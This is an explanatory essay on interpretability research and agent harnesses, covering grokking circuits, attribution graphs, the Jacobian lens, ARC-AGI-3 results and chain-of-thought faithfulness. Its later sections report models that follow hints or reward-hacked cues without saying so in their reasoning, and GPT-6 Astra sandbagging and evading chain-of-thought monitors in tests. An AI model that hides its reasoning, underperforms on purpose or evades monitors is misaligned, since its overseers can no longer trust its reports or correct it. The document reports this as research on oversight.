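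In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum that reaches 113 or more. For example, 70 plus 60 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, it could also solve nearly all the sums it had never seen. Memorisation can't explain this, so the weights had to contain a general method.

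The method treats each number as an angle. Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the point on a circle at angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle exactly k times, so 130 and 17 fall on the same point. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles in four steps:

1. The input weights turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
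2. The attention and MLP parts combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network does this at five frequencies at once and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

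The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, meaning that c is the right answer. This step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. Only step 2 has to multiply one input by the other.

For 70 + 60 at frequency 14, the number 70 lands at 242.1 degrees and 60 at 156.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and their sines are −0.884 and 0.405. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of about 0.79 and a sine of about 0.62, which belong to an angle of 38.2 degrees. The number 17 lands at the same angle. But 25 lands only about three degrees away, so this frequency hardly distinguishes the two. The other four frequencies do:

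| Frequency k | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues found these five frequencies in the trained network, although it gives them slightly different weights. Nobody had programmed the method or the frequencies into the network.

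### The evidence that the network uses this method

The input weights contain strong waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights that turn neurons into answer scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five. The quantities that step 2 should produce explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in neuron activity along these directions. A sum of five cosines, as in step 4, explained 95 percent of the variation in the final scores.

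Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 percent. They could replace 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each using a single frequency, without changing the network's accuracy. When they removed the part of the neurons' output along the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

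Because the researchers knew the network's method, they could also track how it developed during training. They measured the performance of saved versions of the network with only the five frequencies, and with those frequencies removed. The circuit grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new sums remained poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers, but the researchers could not predict when it would happen.

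This account does very well on the four tests. It describes the steps and predicts the answers, and replacing most neurons with formulas worked, which is close to rebuilding the ability. The intact network makes almost no mistakes, so there are few to predict, but the table shows how an edit would weaken it. For example, without frequencies 35 and 52, the wrong answer 25 would score about 2.8, against 3 for the right answer.

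*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes evidence that networks without attention can do modular addition without these identities. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image-generating network that had to produce a picture of the answer.

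Given "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to", GPT-2 small predicts "Anna", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) traced this prediction to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and the last group copies the remaining name. This was one of the early circuits found in a real language model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper among the studies that extended circuit research from images to language. The explanation covers only sentences built from a few templates.

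### Arithmetic in full language models

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text seem to combine many simple rules instead of using such a tidy method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) identified these rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics." One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond to different patterns in the numbers. No single neuron identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but together they give it the highest score.

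Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a conclusion closer to Nanda's in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent a number by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and by a quantity that grows with the number. The models appear to add by rotating around these circles.

In the same year, Anthropic examined its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the total. Another computes the last digit exactly, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The model combines a total in the nineties with a last digit of 5 and outputs 95. The estimate only has to be right to within five, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105.

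These accounts conflict less than they seem to. On the circle with a period of 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Adding them gives one and a half turns, which lands on 5, the last digit of 95. A neuron that responds to position on this circle would look like a heuristic for last digits, and one that responds to the growing quantity would look like a heuristic for a range. The studies may partly describe the same thing, one by how the model stores numbers and the others by what individual units do with them.

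The studies disagree about whether there is a single algorithm for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles representing the inputs and the sum, but not the exact calculation that produces the sum. If the MLPs really multiply sines and cosines, the models have a general method like that of the small transformer. If the MLPs look up pairs of digits, the circle for the sum is only a convenient way to store the result. The studies also cover different models, so more than one answer may be correct.

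### How an attribution graph is built

Anthropic found the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of a model influenced one another on the way to a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one:

1. Build a replacement model. Researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later one.
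2. Match it to the prompt. They run the original model on a prompt and copy its attention weights and scaling factors into the replacement. They also add an error term for whatever the transcoders missed, so both models give exactly the same output on this prompt.
3. Draw the graph. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the likely output tokens. An edge shows how much one node contributed to another.
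4. Prune it. They discard the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, then group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. Check it. They suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention weights in step 2 makes the edges simple to calculate. What reaches a feature is then a weighted sum of the activations before it, so the contribution of a source s to a target t is

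A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the routes from the source to the target. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a combined weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 2. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) uses a sentence about Michael Jordan to illustrate how features combine. In that example, a feature for Jordan and another for sport activate a third for discussing basketball.

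### Two-step recall

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could find that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from texts that mention both. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". A weaker connection ran directly from Dallas to "Austin".

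Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features recorded from another prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", and with Georgia features it answered "Atlanta". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't produce these answers, so the model must have used the state as an intermediate step.

### Rhyme planning

Although a language model writes one token at a time, it can represent possible rhymes before it starts the line they would end. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line.

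When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated "green" instead, the new line led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme. In a test on 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word about 70 percent of the time. The words before the last one also changed, so the model had used information about a future word to choose earlier ones. This is look-ahead in the sense used for Leela, but it resembles search less closely, because the experiment didn't show the model comparing the lines that "rabbit" and "habit" would produce.

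### What the graphs leave out

Anthropic estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they are a poor guide to how well the method would work on a random prompt. Reading one graph could take hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph explains only one output, and the model may use different features to answer another question of the same kind.

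The graph's most important omission is how attention heads select which earlier tokens to read. Sawant and Krejčí distinguish two parts of an attention head, one that determines which earlier token to read and one that determines what to copy from it. Researchers copy the attention weights from the original run, so the graph shows what moved between tokens but not why the head read those tokens. This omits a modest part of the explanation in the Dallas example, but it would omit most of the explanation in the indirect-object circuit, where the crucial step is attending to the right name.

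Another gap comes from the error terms, which make the replacement model's output match the original's on the prompt being studied. Nobody can read what these terms contain, so if much of the influence on an answer passes through them, labelling features can't explain that part of the graph. Researchers also can't see the effect of inactive features, even if the answer depended on their being suppressed.

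### Reading the words that a model could say

A later Anthropic study looked for intermediate steps without training a replacement model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The new lens first translates activations from the middle of a model into the form that the final layer uses:

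J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the final layer for the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a tiny change in the first list would alter the second. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 texts, which removes most of what is specific to any one text. They multiplied the activations by J_ℓ and passed the result to the model's output stage to get a ranked list of words the activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

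This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions without changing the rest of the activations, the model answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate step produced the answer that matched the new step 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

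The depth at which the exchanges take effect suggests that the model finds the animal before it works out the number of legs. Exchanging the animals might have altered the answer directly if the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", but then exchanging "8" and "6" should work at the same depth. Instead, exchanging the intermediate steps took effect about 17 percent earlier, at the median, than exchanging the answers.

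The researchers also applied the method to rhyme and arithmetic. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", it wrote "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers.

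### Abilities that depend on this space

If many parts of a model read the same direction, swapping it for another should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped directions for countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of question. They replaced France with China, for example, by making the same change whether the question was about the capital, the language or the continent. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Models may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or they may store them in directions that don't match the words.

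The clearest contrast came from tasks that used the same information in different ways. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could notice a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones.

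A test of line length gave a similar result. To continue a text with regular line breaks, the model has to track how many characters are in a line. The count didn't appear in the lens while the model did this, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the count, the numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore uses the count in both tasks, but uses the J-space for it only when it has to report the count or do something further with it.

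The researchers also removed the ten strongest directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Under the heaviest ablation, Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math word problems dropped less when it could write out its steps.

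Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to an operation that the context specifies, and not for routine processing. For many practical tasks, however, they say they can't tell in advance which description applies.

### Criticism of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Nanda, thought the evidence for some kind of working memory was overwhelming, and he reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He was less sure of the detailed claims about the structure of the space.

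He also considered whether two-step recall really takes two steps. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general idea of Frenchness with that of a capital city and reach Paris without first identifying France. The difference in depth between the two exchanges is evidence against this shortcut. But on some prompts in his Qwen experiments, exchanging the answer worked about as well as exchanging the intermediate step, so the order may be less clear in other models.

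The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. It shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, as two separate words, and it may miss more diffuse ideas altogether. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those reflect noise or real content that people fail to recognise.

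Nanda's most important reservation is that the lens reveals the variables in a calculation but not the algorithm that computes them. The order of 21, 42 and 49 shows that the model multiplied after it added, but not how it did either. To learn how, researchers would still have to trace the weights, as they did in the small transformer.

The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, called the finding a landmark but pointed out that a language model largely lacks the sustained, recurrent activity that maintains such information in the brain. Four other commentators thought the case for a global workspace was not yet conclusive. The experiments on intermediate steps don't depend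 on this comparison.

### Training a model to have readable circuits

All these methods are attempts to explain a model after training has made it hard to understand. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code and forced almost all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person can follow them.

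In the programming language Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. One sparse model does this with a circuit small enough to describe in full:

1. It records single and double marks separately.
2. Two neurons in the first layer turn this into one signal that there is a quotation mark and another for which kind it is.
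3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
4. The model outputs a closing mark of the same kind.

This explanation includes how the model computes its attention patterns, which attribution graphs leave out. The researchers also checked that the circuit could do the task with the rest of the model disabled, and that the model failed without the circuit. Across their simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

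The researchers used their explanation of another circuit to predict a failure, so it passes the third test more directly than most explanations of language models do. To judge how deeply a list of brackets is nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected long lists to mislead the model, and they did.

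Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The results show that a language model can have readable circuits for simple rules, but not whether training can produce such circuits for the abilities that make large models useful, or whether those abilities need too many connections for a person to follow.

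### A web agent that invents buttons

Researchers chose most of the examples so far because they were likely to be explainable. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) instead began with a practical fault in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of possible actions, but 32.6 percent of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't available.

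A probe on the model's activations could often predict these mistakes before the model had written a word. Given a random mistake and a random valid action, it scored the mistake higher 80 percent of the time. Steering the model away from a similar probe's direction as it began to specify the page element corrected 85 percent of the mistakes but spoiled 7 percent of the valid actions. In 1,000 typical actions, that would correct about 277 mistakes and spoil about 47 valid actions.

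This result is useful, but it doesn't explain the fault. Presenting the same actions as a numbered list instead of JSON made the probe much less accurate and steering much less effective, so the direction apparently captured something about the format as well as the mistake. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help either, because the features that best separated mistakes from valid actions had no obvious connection to the behaviour.

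Attempts to find a circuit were less successful. Amplifying one MLP layer could make a valid action invalid, but it usually produced a meaningless string rather than a plausible search box. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9 percent of the mistakes and made 2.4 percent of the valid actions invalid. Many parts of the model seem to contribute a little to the fault, in ways that testing one part at a time can't detect.

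Activation patching, which worked well for Paris and Rome, was hard to apply to web tasks because it needs two prompts that differ in one respect, and two steps on different websites differ in almost everything. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by removing the action the model had correctly chosen, but the model then made a mistake in only 38 percent of cases. Corrupting the list of actions wasn't a clean test either, because in half of the valid steps the model had used the same page element earlier and could recover it from its action history.

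The study covers one fault in one model, and better tools or a more capable model might give clearer results. But the difficulty with matched prompts comes from the task, because an agent's choices change what it sees next. Two runs that begin almost identically may have little in common after one step.

### Which abilities have yielded to tracing

Tracing has worked best where researchers could guess the intermediate steps and write prompts that change only one of them. Such steps include finding the carry or last digit in a sum, the state in a question about Dallas, and the rhyme in a couplet. Researchers could then tell whether swapping the model's representation of a step for one from another prompt produced the right new answer. Where the possible inputs and outputs are also few enough to list completely, as in modular addition, the explanation can cover nearly everything the network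 does.

Tracing abilities to mechanisms has worked much less well for judgements with no agreed intermediate steps. When a model decides that a summary should leave out a paragraph, or that a website probably has a search box, nobody can say in advance which variables it ought to compute. The routine skills that survive removal of the J-space are also hard to explain. Continuing a passage in fluent Spanish takes a lot of grammar and vocabulary, yet swapping the word "Spanish" for another in the J-space has no effect on it, so an explanation would have to come from parts of the model that don't correspond to words.

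Even successful accounts of large models usually identify only the order of the steps. Researchers can show that a model represents Texas before Austin, and they can replace Texas with California, but they have mostly not explained how the weights connect a state to its capital. The table of facts in those weights may have no shorter description, like the chess endgame with two bishops against a knight. In that case, a complete account of how a model recalls capitals would consist of the lookup procedure and a list of the capitals.

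## Written reasoning, tools and surrounding software

On its own, a language model only assigns probabilities to the next token. To fix a program or book a flight, it needs software that runs it repeatedly, keeps a record and carries out the actions specified in its output. This software is called a harness, and the model and harness together are called an agent. Much of an agent is readable, including the harness code, the instructions, the documents it retrieves and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before its answer. But only some of these parts have to work the way their text suggests.

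### Which parts must run as written

A typical harness repeats a short control loop:

1. It puts together the text the model will read, which includes the instructions, the user's request and the history so far.
2. It runs the model, token by token, until the model finishes a message.
3. If the message contains a tool call, such as a request to search a database, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
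4. If the history has become too long, the harness deletes or summarises part of it.
5. It returns to step 1, unless the model has given a final answer or reached a limit.

The loop is ordinary code and does exactly what its text specifies, but the model may not follow its instructions. Suppose a shop tells its agent not to refund more than $100 without approval. The model will probably follow the rule, but it may misread it or make an exception for a persuasive customer. If a programmer puts the same limit into the refund tool, the tool will reject a request for $150 whatever the model writes.

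| Part | What it is | Must it run as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop and permission checks | Code | Yes |
| Instructions | Text that people wrote | No, the model may misread or ignore them |
| Retrieved documents | Text that a search program selected | No, the model may ignore or misinterpret them |
| Tool calls | Requests that the model wrote | The tool runs as written, but the model chooses what to request |
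| Tool results | Output of the tool | No, the model may draw the wrong conclusion from them |
| Chain of thought | Text that the model wrote | No, the model may reach an answer that doesn't follow from it |

The web agent that invented buttons was given its list of permitted actions only as text. Code could have rejected every action that wasn't on the list, but the model would still have had to choose a good action from the list. Many search programs use a neural network to decide which documents are relevant, so even readable retrieval code can depend on a learned judgement that can't be read in the code.

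### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and goal of each game by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on the same games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

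The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model decides what to write in its notes, and only these notes carry its thinking forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations by replacing older material with a condensed version.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

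| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At equal effort, the Provider Adapter added between 36 and 81 points. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, runs with the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

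OpenAI had already described the problem in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one added.

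Lost reasoning may help explain Astra's gap too, but it doesn't easily account for the bottom row of the table, where the Provider Adapter added 61.5 points at the "none" setting. If Astra wrote no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, so something else must have helped, perhaps the fuller record of the conversation. Oddly, Astra also did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. It may have put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept, but ARC Prize didn't test this.

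### What the comparison says about the model and the harness

Astra's weights were the same in both runs, so only the harness can explain the difference. Neither harness contains a rule for solving a puzzle. The better one gave the model access to more of its earlier work, but the model still had to make use of it. With similar help, Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the public games. As with search and the network in a game program, no single percentage of the score can be attributed to the harness.

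The reverse mistake is to credit the model with a gain that came partly from the harness. News reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison, and that the fair one is Astra's 62.7 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent. That is still a very large improvement in one model generation.

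More software doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) also ran a contest on these games, and one prize-winning entry had its best run with all its extra software turned off. By contrast, Strands Agents claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. The higher figure is the vendor's own, and it can't be compared with the official one unless both runs used the same games.

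On the Standard harness, Astra could retain information only by writing it in visible notes. It developed a shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces. Other notes listed the next moves in order. A person who knows the game can follow these notes and compare them with what Astra did. Astra played much better on the other harness, the Provider Adapter, but its preserved reasoning there was hidden from ARC Prize, so outsiders could inspect less of its thinking.

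A third test, in a harness called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs, which are much easier to check. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Nobody at OpenAI wrote these programs, but their steps are explicit. A person can read the route finder, replay it and predict where it will fail. The decision to write it, and the guess about the game's rules that it relies on, still came from the network.

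### Why written reasoning can be real computation

Once the harness adds a token to the text, the model reads it as input in every later step. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add the two. Each forward pass needs to do only a small part of the work, and the text stores the intermediate results. If someone changes 282 to 292 before the model continues, the model will probably answer 1,702 instead of 1,692.

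Writing also lets a model carry out longer chains of calculation. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a late layer's results can reach an early layer only through the token that the model writes. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform at most 60 layers of calculation in sequence before it writes anything. After 1,000 tokens, the longest possible sequence is 60,000 layers long. Each token carries little information, since a choice among 100,000 tokens amounts to less than 17 bits, but the model can write many tokens.

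This also fits Gurnee and colleagues' ablation experiment, in which writing out the steps partly protected Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on math word problems.

Even so, the words may not describe how the model found its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, rather than the two paths they had found. It gave that explanation after answering, but a model could also write one like it beforehand, by settling on an answer in the first forward pass and then producing a plausible argument for it.

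### Removing and editing the steps

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering the text. Lanham, Chen, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested an Anthropic model this way in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the output. They had the model reason about multiple-choice questions, then cut the reasoning short and made it answer immediately. In other trials, they inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same despite these changes, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning.

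Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. A row of dots of the same length in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so in that model the additional forward passes alone did not help and the content of the words mattered. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning than smaller ones did.

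A model's written explanation may still be correct even if the model would have given the same answer without it, just as a person who already knows that whales are mammals can give a correct argument for it. But someone who wants to know why the model answered a science question as it did can't assume that the written argument was the reason.

### Anthropic's hint experiments

Removing steps from a chain of thought can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote down. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tests for such influences by planting hints. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, or data in the prompt that appeared to contain the answer key. If a model changed its answer to the hinted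 one, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint, and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek's model R1 in 39 percent. When the hint presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to a system, Claude acknowledged using the hint 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. Claude's unfaithful explanations averaged about 2,060 tokens and its faithful ones about 1,440, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Many of the longer explanations gave elaborate arguments for the hinted answer.

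The researchers also trained models in six artificial settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99 percent of the prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in their written reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. A person who relied on that reasoning would almost always have missed the faulty scoring rule.

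METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Following a simple hint takes no reasoning, so a model can use one without writing anything about it. METR repeated the experiment with hints that were much harder to use, such as ones that required a calculation to find out which answer they favoured. When the hints were too hard for the models to use without writing out the steps, the calculation almost always appeared in the chain of thought. Even when a model didn't say it had used a hint, another language model could usually tell from the text.

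The two results are consistent because a model can be swayed by a professor's opinion within a single forward pass but can't carry out a long calculation in one. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to how a model solved a hard problem than to why it preferred one of several easy answers. As models learn to do more in one forward pass, however, they need to write down their reasoning for fewer tasks.

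### How readable the reasoning is in late 2026

Companies now use software to check chains of thought for signs of trouble, such as a plan to tamper with a test. Monitorability is how well a reader, usually another model, can detect a particular behaviour from the chain of thought and actions of the model being monitored. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a monitor may catch a problem even if the chain of thought is largely incomplete.

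OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, a safety report released with the model, calls the decrease "substantial" and finds it across most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on a measure of this control, up from 16.1 percent for Sol.

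Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to avoid detection. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. The results show what Astra can do when instructed, but don't measure how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. METR's experiments give reason to expect the same.

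OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra may have behaved better. If some of those flags depended on what the monitors read in the chain of thought, it may also have received fewer because it wrote less incriminating text. The count alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI concludes in the system card that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

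Forkast also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers several times before producing a token. That would change the earlier arithmetic, because a model that ran its 60 layers four times would perform 240 layers of calculation in sequence before it had to write anything. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed tracking this quantity, which it calls opaque serial depth. Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate it before training begins, whereas measurements of monitorability depend on which tasks the testers choose. But it gives only an upper limit, since a model may not learn to use all the depth available.

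Another approach is to measure what models can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research gave models easy mathematics problems and required an immediate answer, with no chain of thought. For each model, it then estimated how long a person would take on problems that the model solves 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the results are better for comparing models with one another than with people.

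Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview assesses the risk from opaque (unwritten) reasoning alongside the ability to keep secrets. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 and is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi writes, citing its system card, that the model has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, but that Anthropic doesn't consider them strong enough to undermine its case that the model is safe.

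### Chain of thought and search tree

When a model plays chess, its chain of thought can look much like a search program's log. Both might contain a knight sacrifice that fails to a pawn capture, a quiet move, and the check that is finally chosen. The program chose its move by comparing the values in its log, so a reader can calculate whether changing the value at the end of one line would change the choice. If the reader edits the chain of thought instead, they have to run the model again to see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues found that it may not change at all.

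The log is also complete, so if a move isn't in the search tree, the program didn't examine it. A model's written reasoning may omit a move that the model considered and rejected within a single forward pass, or may include a false claim that it considered every reply.

Still, a chain of thought can give a reason in words, which a search tree can't. The lines in a chess program's search tree end in numbers such as 0.62, while a language model can write that the king is exposed. That may be the real reason for a move, part of the reason or a plausible invention, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

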